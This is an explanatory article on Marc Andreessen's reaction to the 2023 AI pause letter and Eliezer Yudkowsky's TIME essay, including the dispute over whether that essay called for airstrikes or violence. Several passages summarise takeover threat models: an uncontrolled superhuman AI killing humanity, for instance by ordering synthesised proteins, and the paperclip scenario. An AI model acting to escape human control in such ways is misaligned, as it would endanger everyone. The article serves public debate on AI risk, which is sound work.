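# Marc Andreessen's reaction to the 2023 AI pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay

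## What the pause letter and the TIME essay asked for

Marc Andreessen is an American programmer and venture capitalist who co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that popularized the web in the early 1990s. He then co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for six months. The same week Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about advanced AI for some twenty years, argued in TIME for a far longer and stricter stop. Andreessen rejected such calls, at greatest length in a June 2023 essay. Much of the disagreement is about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future.

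### The pause letter

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but reached the news on Wednesday 29 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The institute's staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the text had appeared on social media before the embargo ended, and that pranksters or malicious people had added false names to the list before anyone could check them. The staff had drafted the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories did not see the text until the institute asked them to sign it.

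The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatories on its first day, according to Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the total above 1,800 by that Friday, and by 5 May there were 27,565. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* of more than 30,000, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page shows 31,810. The institute conceded that some signatories agreed with it only in part.

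The pause letter asked all AI labs to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted to halt only training, the long computation in which developers build a model from data. Labs could continue research on existing models and keep selling products already on the market. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly among themselves, governments were to impose a moratorium.

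Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", as Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained to Reuters. The institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but it named no figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation went into GPT-4, so outsiders could only have estimated the threshold.

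Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough that a system built to them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers and policymakers were meanwhile to speed up work on AI governance, including regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute admitted that all this would take longer than half a year, but hoped that companies racing each other would use the break to start coordinating. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

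The letter also mixed two kinds of worry in one paragraph. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". It also asked about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and about losing control of civilization. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, thought these were fundamentally different problems that need different remedies. He was confident that the institute had combined them on purpose, since a pause in training is a first step against either.

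Mowshowitz supported the letter but thought it had done damage by mixing extinction risk with other harms. The institute wanted labs to build powerful systems only when people could be "confident that their effects will be positive" and that any dangers could be managed. That test might make sense for extinction risk, but if the effects include lost jobs and bad information, hardly any new technology could meet it in advance, and Mowshowitz considered it close to an undeclared ban. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press. He also asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz replied that six weeks would achieve nothing and that nobody would agree to six years. He took the other two questions seriously and would have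 answered both by narrowing the test to existential risk.

Mowshowitz thought the pause would have changed very little directly. At most four organisations could have trained a model beyond GPT-4 in that time, and all of them could have kept collecting data, refining their methods and building products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Mowshowitz valued the pause as practice, because labs that had once managed to stop together might manage it again when it mattered more.

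### The TIME essay

Yudkowsky granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and wrote that he respected the people who had signed. He refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

The institute had written of "human-competitive" intelligence, but Yudkowsky was concerned with the stage after that, when AI becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate beforehand where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like the conditions of 2023, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Survival was possible in principle, he wrote, but it would require precision, preparation, new scientific insight, and probably a different sort of system from the current ones, which are made of enormous arrays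 of numbers that no one can read.

That forecast rests on two claims. The first is that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people or about sentient life in general, so by default they would get one that does not. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. This claim does not depend on whether the AI is conscious, which Yudkowsky treated as a separate moral problem.

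The other claim is that humanity would lose. He supported it mostly with comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also gave one concrete example of how an AI could act outside the computer. Laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and an AI could use this service to build artificial life forms. The comparisons illustrate how large a gap in ability he means, but they do not establish that an AI would open up such a gap before anyone noticed and reacted, and a reader who doubts that will reject the argument at this step.

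Engineers can usually learn from their failures because someone survives to study them. If the first serious failure with a superhuman AI kills everyone, the work has to succeed on what Yudkowsky called "the first really critical try". He thought this would be an extraordinary demand in any branch of engineering, and saw no one preparing to meet it. OpenAI said it intended to have a future AI do the work of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

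That is also why six months looked useless to him. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought solving safety, even in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could reasonably take at least half as long. The letter's pause would have covered less than two per cent of those thirty years. The thirty years are a guess by analogy, since the essay does not tie the difficulty of safety to the age of the field. But even if the work takes only five years, six months is not enough.

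Yudkowsky did not expect the laboratories to stop by themselves. He wrote that many researchers believed they were heading for catastrophe but kept going because they thought others would continue if they quit. He thought outsiders would have to solve this problem for them. He called for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which developers train the most powerful models, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use in a training run and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. He considered an exemption for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters. He also accepted that states might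 have to enforce the halt by military force, and the wording of that passage caused a separate dispute.

People could favour both appeals. Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, signed the letter as a step in the right direction, though he preferred the essay. The letter asked a handful of companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, by agreement if possible, but Yudkowsky wanted all states to ban large training runs indefinitely. An objection to one proposal can therefore fail to address the other. For example, some critics might oppose the letter by warning that the six-month pause would never end, but Yudkowsky openly proposed a ban with no end date.

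### What other critics objected to

That warning came from the economist Tyler Cowen. In *The permanent pause?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he asked whether regulation had ever worked so well even in fields simpler than AI, and recalled the Washington saying that nothing is as permanent as the temporary. He found no sign that the drafters had thought about how legislatures and agencies actually behave, or about America's need to stay ahead of hostile powers. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), he added that even a voluntary pause would draw in Congress. Politicians would polarise the question, no one could say what proof would allow work to resume, and talent might leave some of America's most innovative companies.

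Mowshowitz replied that the pause was not a government programme, and that demanding a full theory of regulation from a two-page letter was like refusing a ceasefire until the trade treaty is ready. He is right that the first step did not involve the government, but the institute had named a government moratorium as the fallback and new regulators as part of the goal, so Cowen was right that the state had a role in the proposal. Cowen's question about what proof would end the pause is close to Aaronson's third question, and the letter contains no good answer to it.

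Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer and head of Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter. He wrote that no one could realistically stop every team from scaling up its models unless governments stepped in, and that governments pausing technologies they do not understand would hurt competition and set a terrible precedent. On 7 April he and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against the pause in a public conversation titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). The following week, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) went further and called the letter's premises about harm sensationalistic. He thought losing control of a runaway AI was unlikely and that six months would make little difference on a journey of decades. His text refers to "AI doomsayers" and its heading to "AI doomers". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks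 advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, and it was evidently in use well before June.

Many people shared Ng's doubt that a pause was feasible. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported that Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, doubted at a conference that week that there was "a single plug" to pull. No six-month pause followed. Still, as Mowshowitz remarked, it is odd to oppose a call for coordination by saying that nobody will coordinate, because that objection would rule out every such call.

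Others brought up China. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-funded think tank, wanted the United States to press on and not let China gain an advantage. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who saw "no way" that the Chinese or the Russians would stop. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first half of that reply doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, because the halt he wanted was indefinite. He needed China to join, and wrote that it would have to see that America was not seeking an advantage.

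Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described the letter as "dripping with #AIHype". She objected that the institute had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she co-wrote on the harms of large language models, to support the letter's opening sentence. In posts that Kahn quoted, she wrote that those harms came from the concentration of power in a few hands, from systems that reproduce oppression, and from damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and never from AI being too powerful. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported a joint statement that Bender and three of her co-authors then issued. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them.

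Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that when the institute cites an author, it claims their support only for that sentence. On hype, the institute conceded that it might be wrong about how near human-level AI was, but said the stakes were too high to assume it was wrong. Axios paraphrased some of Bender's camp as saying that ChatGPT was just auto-complete on steroids. That estimate has aged badly, but Bender's complaint about who holds power over the technology does not depend on it.

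Bender's side also wanted help from regulators, whom Cowen distrusted. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* urged regulators to prioritise transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. It was published by DAIR, the research institute founded by Bender's co-author Timnit Gebru. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Ng opposed a government pause but, according to Mowshowitz's summary, also favoured rules on transparency and auditing. Ng borrowed from Bender's side as well, listing hype among the harms of talking about speculative risks, and closed by thanking Bender and Narayanan.

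## What Andreessen said, and when

Andreessen had taken a public position on AI safety months before either appeal. On 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he equated "AI regulation", "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "AI censorship" on Twitter. Two minutes later he added "AI is a tool for use by people" and "Censoring AI = censoring people". Global Nerdy's blog post *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take* includes a screenshot of the first message and The Intercept's account of both. The Intercept was writing about prejudiced answers from ChatGPT, so by "safety" Andreessen probably meant filters on what a chatbot may write. He did not mention extinction, but in June 2023 he repeated the ideas that AI is a tool and that restricting it means censoring its users.

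On 5 March 2023, Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen was not worried about AI taking people's jobs, because much of the economy does not let new technology disrupt it. This was more than three weeks before the pause letter made the news.

No known dated post, reply or interview from between 28 March and 5 June 2023 shows Andreessen commenting on the pause letter or the TIME essay, though he may have written posts or replies that nobody reproduced. Meyer's 30 March list of the letter's critics does not include him, nor does the text of Mowshowitz's much longer round-up.

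### The June essay

Andreessen made his full case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay about AI risk in general that he published on his firm's website on 6 June 2023. Guzman (*Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* 2023) called it a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words.

He began by defining AI as mathematics and code that teach computers to handle knowledge roughly as people do, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He argued that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about, so machines that add to it should improve those things further. He promised every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He also expected fewer deaths in war, because commanders would make better decisions. He concluded that developing AI was "a moral obligation" and that anyone who wanted to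 delay it would have to justify the delay.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs posted an annotated copy of the essay online. He objected that its list of what intelligence has achieved omits weapons. He also noticed that AI is "infinitely compassionate" at the start of the essay but only code that wants nothing a few pages later.

Andreessen attributed the widespread fear of AI to moral panic, a wave of irrational fear that he said every important technology has set off, from electric lighting to the internet. He conceded that many technologies had done harm, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. But he argued that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate and makes the serious ones harder to deal with.

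He then asked who was feeding the panic, and borrowed the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers", which he credited only to "economists". Bruce Yandle introduced it in a 1983 article, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they get the Sunday trade to themselves. Andreessen instead used the example of national Prohibition in the 1920s. In his AI version, the Baptists sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from startups and open-source competitors.

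He argued that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a way to break up banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the big banks had taken over the reform and had since grown much larger. This is an argument about regulatory capture, in which established firms bend the rules meant to restrain them, and he thought it held "even when the Baptists are right". It therefore doesn't show whether they are right, and he said he still had to answer their arguments on the merits.

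Andreessen argued that the fear of extinction from AI is a category error. Animals and people, he said, come from billions of years of evolution in which they had to fight to survive, but AI does not. In his view, AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, "because it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This reply works against a story in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers, but it works less well against Yudkowsky, whose argument did not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

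Andreessen also called the warnings unscientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. This uncertainty made him doubt the whole claim. Yudkowsky had also said that nobody can calculate where the critical thresholds lie, but he saw that as a reason to stop.

Andreessen said he would question the warners' motives, which he normally would not do, because their position was so extreme and already called for physical violence. He suggested that people who build or fund AI while warning about it may be boasting, and quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Others, he said, make a living from such warnings, since AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". He also suggested that some warners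 belong to a cult.

He wrote that AI risk "has developed into a cult" and that this was obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said the cult had drawn in fringe characters, some real industry experts and wealthy donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He then copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming and that a devoted group will survive it or bring it about. He added the AI equivalents in square brackets, including "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI".

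In the essay, Andreessen wrote "AI risk cult", "apocalypse cult" and "AI risk doomers". People often shorten this passage to "doomer cult", a phrase he did not use there. The shorthand is fair to his meaning but should not be quoted as his. Comparing a group to a cult might explain why it talks the way it does, but would not show whether an AI could kill people.

Extinction was the first of five risks he discussed, and he dismissed the next three as well. The second was harm to society through hate speech and misinformation, where he returned to his theme of December 2022. He argued that once a framework for restricting speech exists, officials and activists always demand more restrictions, as he said he had seen on social media. *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023), published the next day, took its headline from this section. Andreessen also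 claimed that people worried about such harms had come to use the term "AI alignment", while those worried about extinction said "AI safety". That is wrong in at least one prominent case, because Yudkowsky used "alignment" when writing about extinction in the TIME essay.

On jobs, he argued that machines lower prices, which leaves people more money to spend on other things, and that this new demand creates new work. On inequality, he argued that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. He accepted the fifth risk, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws against those people and to use AI to defend against threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

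After the five risks he added one more, which he called the greatest of all: that China would win global dominance in AI and use it for authoritarian control. He therefore proposed that AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", the big ones without regulatory capture and startups without government help or obstruction. He wanted no regulatory barriers for open-source AI. Governments, he said, should work with companies on defensive uses of AI, and the West should use its full private, scientific and public strength to beat China. He borrowed Ronald Reagan's line on the Cold War, "We win, they lose", to describe this last goal.

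### The letter and the TIME essay in his links

Andreessen responded to both texts in a single sentence of his essay, ten weeks after they appeared. He complained that the believers were arguing for "bizarre and extreme restrictions", ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". Judging by the order of the links in that sentence, he linked the ban to a New York Times story of 29 March about the pause letter, the airstrikes to the TIME essay, and nuclear war to a post on the economics blog MishTalk with "lunatics" in its web address. He named neither the letter nor Yudkowsky in the essay, and he never used the word "pause".

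Andreessen's sentence describes the letter badly, since the letter called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, which is far short of a ban on AI development. Cowen gave a reason to think that a short pause would become a long one, but Andreessen did not. The sentence is closer to Yudkowsky's essay, in which he accepted that states might enforce a halt by force, though he has disputed how critics interpreted that passage. Jacobs thought the sentence unfair for another reason. He considered Yudkowsky about as extreme as AI's critics get, and objected that Andreessen went on to treat his extreme views as typical of them.

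Another passage reads like a reply to Yudkowsky, although it doesn't link to him. Andreessen wrote that stopping AI from spreading would take something like a world government "monitoring and controlling all computers" and "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs". Yudkowsky's plan did not call for controlling all computers, but his cap on training runs would fall over time and so apply to smaller and smaller machines.

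Andreessen thought so much force would be necessary because AI, unlike plutonium, is only "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses. But the largest models also need a great many specialised chips. Later that month he acknowledged in an interview that governments could restrict chips because, like plutonium, they are physical. He doubted that the restrictions would last, since other buyers would resell the chips and a determined country would find a way around the rules. That objection is more serious than the one about black helicopters, and it would also apply to Yudkowsky's plan.

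The links in the cult section also lead to Yudkowsky. One goes to a former insider's account of experiences at and around his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Where Andreessen called the writings of cults "often creative and fascinating", he apparently linked to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. In the speech section, a link on human values goes to a Future of Life Institute page. Andreessen clearly knew who his opponents were and chose not to name them.

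### Why he wrote it

Andreessen discussed the essay publicly in June. On 15 June, the podcast Moment of Zen released *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a recording of his Twitter conversation with Troynikov, the founder of the AI database company Chroma. The next day, Andreessen's firm posted *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), in which he argued that the free market should decide AI's future.

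Andreessen explained his reasons most fully to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. On 29 June, Shin (2023) reported on the interview in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen said that the technology industry has a duty to explain what it is doing, and that there was an unscientific and hysterical movement against AI. He said people could hold any opinion they liked, but "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels and other capitals too. He felt he could no longer let the demands for regulation continue.

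Andreessen said he had also become more vocal because some of the doomers had helped invent the technology, and the public might assume they could also predict its effects on society. He thought experts were often terrible at such predictions outside their own field, and cited the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

The March texts may not have provoked him. He mentioned neither when he discussed AI with Thompson, and he had been hostile to AI safety since at least December. The dates of his links also fit his own explanation. In his essay he linked to a New York Post story of 26 January about scientists who warned that rogue AI could kill everyone, and to the New York Times report of 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google. When he wrote about people whose employers pay them to attack AI, he linked to a Brookings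 post of 22 May and a Washington Post opinion piece of 26 May, both on regulating AI. His essay also came long after the letter and the TIME essay, and most of it was about other things.

On the other hand, Andreessen justified questioning people's motives by citing "violence", an idea that came from the TIME essay or from other people's interpretations of it. The two explanations are compatible, since the letter and the essay had helped bring the subject to Washington. Most likely, they gave him some of his targets and one of his angriest passages, while the prospect of legislation led him to write. This conclusion rests partly on his own later account, and his firm invests in AI companies.

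Thompson mostly agreed with Andreessen but pressed him on several points, and some of Andreessen's answers go further than the essay. One point was the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Andreessen thought this contradicted itself, because the machine would have to be clever enough to escape every control and "so stupid" that its only goal was making paperclips. Doomers answer with orthogonality, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen's own view relied on a similar idea, since he expected machines far smarter than people to have no drives at all.

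Andreessen replied that chatbots could already reason well about morality, which he thought disproved the claim that a superintelligence couldn't. But a system can argue skilfully about right and wrong without acting on its conclusions, as people often do. So Thompson's objection still stands. If intelligence does not bring a will to power, there is no obvious reason it should bring the judgment to reject a goal like making as many paperclips as possible.

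Thompson also asked what would count against Andreessen's own view. Andreessen pointed to existing systems and asked whether they were seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of Earth. In Stratechery, he said he would change his mind if an AI decided on its own to do "incredibly devious things", such as building its own chip plants or hiring a hitman to kill him. That is a real test, but on Yudkowsky's view the result might come too late to be useful.

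Andreessen said he held what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, a distrust of sweeping plans and a preference for going a step at a time. When Thompson asked how that fitted with his hopes for AI, Andreessen answered that he expected benefits to come gradually, as engineers built things, tested them and fixed what went wrong. In the essay, though, he had imagined "a straight spiral up to a material utopia" and wanted to push AI into the economy as fast as possible.

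Asked whether open source might help China, which he wanted to beat, Andreessen said he assumed that Chinese spies already got "basically nightly updates of everything" from the American labs. That assumption weakens his case, because if it is true, building faster would not give America much of a lead. A pause in American labs would also slow the flow of secrets to China, which makes it less obvious that China would gain from one.

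### The rest of 2023

Thompson had suspected that Andreessen made the China argument because it would appeal to people in Washington. In July Andreessen described two kinds of conversation about AI policy in Washington, one full of hostility to technology companies and the other about China (Fortune, 2023). Once China came up, he said, "It's a completely different conversation", and people wanted American AI companies to succeed. He may well have believed the argument too, since he repeated that China's leaders see AI as a means of controlling their population.

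He came closest to addressing a pause directly in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he posted on Monday 16 October. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that his argument applied to any pause in AI development, because AI might save lives that would otherwise be lost. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* (2023) quoted the harshest phrase, that holding AI back "is a form of murder". This goes further than the "moral obligation" he wrote of in June. He also listed enemies, but described them as "not bad people—but rather bad ideas", which is milder than calling his opponents cultists or paid doomers. By then he had some influence in Washington. Axios wrote that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he would attend Schumer's forum on AI the following week.

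In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Andreessen posted heavily about the company. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, described him on 19 November as furious at the AI "doomer" movement in general.

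## Did the TIME essay call for violence?

Andreessen was referring to the TIME essay when he complained that the AI risk believers were "already calling for physical violence". Yudkowsky maintains that he proposed a treaty and was frank about what enforcing it might take. They disagree mostly about what counts as calling for violence, but also partly about what the essay says.

### The two passages

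Yudkowsky discussed force in two places. First, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Second, he asked diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He wrote that allied nuclear countries should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

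People have accused Yudkowsky of at least four things because of these lines. The first is encouraging private attacks on AI companies, but every measure in the essay is for governments to take. The second is wanting states to use force against treaty members that cheat. He implied this by asking for a ban without exceptions, but he described no such case. The third is wanting to strike a country that had never joined the treaty. He openly proposed this, and it is the only strike in the essay. The fourth is wanting states to use nuclear weapons. He did not ask for that, though he accepted that a nuclear war might follow.

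Yudkowsky had to clarify the nuclear passage on 31 March, two days after publication. He said he meant an exchange "initiated by the other country", and that the alliance should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He added that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The original sentence doesn't specify who would use them first, so a hurried reader could misunderstand it. But the only attack he had proposed was an airstrike, and his explanation fits the text better than reading it as a call for a nuclear first strike.

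Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is closer to the essay than it sounds. Yudkowsky did rank nuclear war as the lesser disaster, but he did not propose one. Andreessen got this wrong when he listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the supposed cult's beliefs, more than two months after the clarification.

Andreessen was more accurate elsewhere in the June essay, where he wrote that the believers' precautionary stance "may require large amounts of physical violence and death". The word "may" keeps the condition that Yudkowsky had attached. In the next paragraph, Andreessen dropped the condition and wrote that the same people are "already calling for" violence. He also described them as arguing that society must take precautions because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, which is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

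### The case against Yudkowsky

In April 2023, Mike Solana published *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* in his technology newsletter, Pirate Wires. He wrote that Yudkowsky had moved the debate "in the direction of violence". He argued that the AI apocalypse was speculation, so the only violence in the story that wasn't speculative was what Yudkowsky had just suggested and justified. Solana didn't think a country should bomb a nuclear superpower to avert something that might never happen, but he said he would reconsider if shown real evidence of an impending catastrophe.

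Solana recalled that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Other scientists were alarmed or scornful, the work continued, and the atmosphere did not ignite. But the physicists could calculate this risk, and did so before they tested a bomb. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a superhuman AI.

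Solana also worried about private violence. He compared people who fear AI to opponents of abortion, and said the only opponents he had believed were those who planted bombs at clinics, because anyone who really thought a factory down the road was killing babies would do something about it. He ended with the warning "You're going to get someone killed." He did not expect Yudkowsky to take up arms, but thought some unstable reader might.

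Mowshowitz, who wrote a long defence of the TIME essay, noticed that Solana faulted the believers either way. If they stay peaceful, they must be insincere, and if someone else turns violent, it is their fault. The complaint about insincerity is weak, since people can be sincere and also think that bombs would not help. But Solana's prediction about unstable readers could be right even if every leading "doomer" is sincere and peaceful.

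Calmer objections came from people who shared some of Yudkowsky's fear, in the comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a post about the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries whether or not they had signed, and wrote, "That is not a treaty enforcement mechanism." Another suggested that a "rogue" data centre might belong to a reckless private group rather than a government. Someone replied that unless the group worked from a ship in international waters, it would be on some country's territory, and bombing it would be a serious incursion.

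A third critic was "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI and supported international treaties, but called bombing Chinese data centres "suicidal". He accepted that greatly increasing the risk of nuclear war made sense for someone who was 99 per cent sure of doom. He put the chance of doom below 20 per cent, as he believed most experts did, and at those odds thought the plan "absolutely insane". His objection would apply just as much if everyone agreed to call the strikes law enforcement, because it is about the odds of doom and the consequences of the strikes.

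### The reply that all law rests on force

Yudkowsky gave his main answer on 30 March. He argued that people who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty, he said, may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit such consequences instead of hiding them behind euphemisms. Critics were free to argue that his treaty did not justify the force involved, and he had described that force partly so that they could. But he thought it shameful to quote a call for law as a call for "violence", because in ordinary speech that word usually means unlawful force.

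Mowshowitz agreed, and said that without this distinction nobody could meaningfully oppose private violence. He said a "call for violence" normally means a call for unlawful acts, for a specific and imminent attack, or for launching a war. Including war makes his position harder to defend, because bombing another country's data centre would be an act of war. He would answer that Yudkowsky asked for the willingness to strike in the hope that nobody would build the data centre, just as police are willing to shoot bank robbers so that people do not rob banks.

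Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, defended the same point in April 2026 in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* He compared the policy to a tree of possibilities with one violent branch, which the world reaches only if someone breaks the treaty. He said it was "actively misleading" to describe the whole tree as a call for violence. His guest, the AI engineer John Alioto, replied that Shapira was defending a milder proposal than the one in TIME, which made no exception for allies, data centre workers, or countries that had agreed to nothing. Alioto asked whether the alliance would bomb a data centre under the Kremlin.

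Alioto was right about the text. Shapira spoke of someone violating a treaty, but the country in Yudkowsky's example is not a party to the treaty. Yudkowsky also took less comfort than Shapira in the hope that no bombs would be dropped. In his 30 March note, he wrote that threatening such things without having to do them was "not very morally distinct" from doing them. By that standard, anyone who supports threatening a strike must also be able to justify carrying it out.

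Andreessen wanted governments to enforce existing laws, which also depends on police and prisons, so he does not object to state force as such. He could consistently argue that the force Yudkowsky proposes is reckless, or that the danger is imaginary, but it is harder for him to object to the proposal simply because it involves force.

### Countries that never signed

The comparison with ordinary law works fairly well for countries that join the treaty and then cheat, since they have accepted the rules. It works badly for countries that never join, because a treaty doesn't normally bind them, whereas a citizen has to obey even a law he voted against. Yudkowsky conceded in his note of 31 March that most international agreements bind only their signatories, as critics had said, and he called an alliance that would strike outsiders "extraordinary".

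He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added Israel's 2007 raid on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that no one was suggesting bombing Russia. Osirak is also a poor example of law enforcement, because the UN Security Council condemned the raid and Iraq, unlike Israel, had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

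A defender on the same forum instead compared the plan with the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggested that a country that refused to join and then openly built such weapons would expect the members to retaliate, possibly by force. He expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought smaller countries might give in. But the convention does not authorise its members to attack such a country. Under the UN Charter, they would have to claim self-defence or get the Security Council's approval.

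The council can impose duties on countries that never signed a treaty, so if the great powers agreed on a ban, they could make it binding on a small state that stayed out. They could not do this to China or to Russia, which was Yudkowsky's example in March 2023, because both can veto any resolution.

Yudkowsky used an easier case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 essay. In this scenario, North Korea, which is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China, both terrified, warn it to shut the site down or lose it to conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he did not want fear of one to decide the matter. He also argued for stating the threat bluntly in advance, because wars have often started when one side failed to predict what the other would do. One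 of his examples was Hitler, who by one account read Britain's polite warnings about Poland as conciliatory.

In the same essay he defined lawful force as force that is predictable and avoidable, and that comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. This definition covers countries outside the treaty, as long as someone warns them clearly. But Yudkowsky admits that predictable force can still be "terribly unjust", and a clear warning does not give anyone the right to use it.

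His case for intervening in a country that never signed has to rest on self-defence. He argues that a superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so its builders cannot treat it as their own business. Other countries would have a strong reason to intervene if he is right, but would otherwise be bombing a computer centre and risking nuclear war for nothing.

### Later plans for using force

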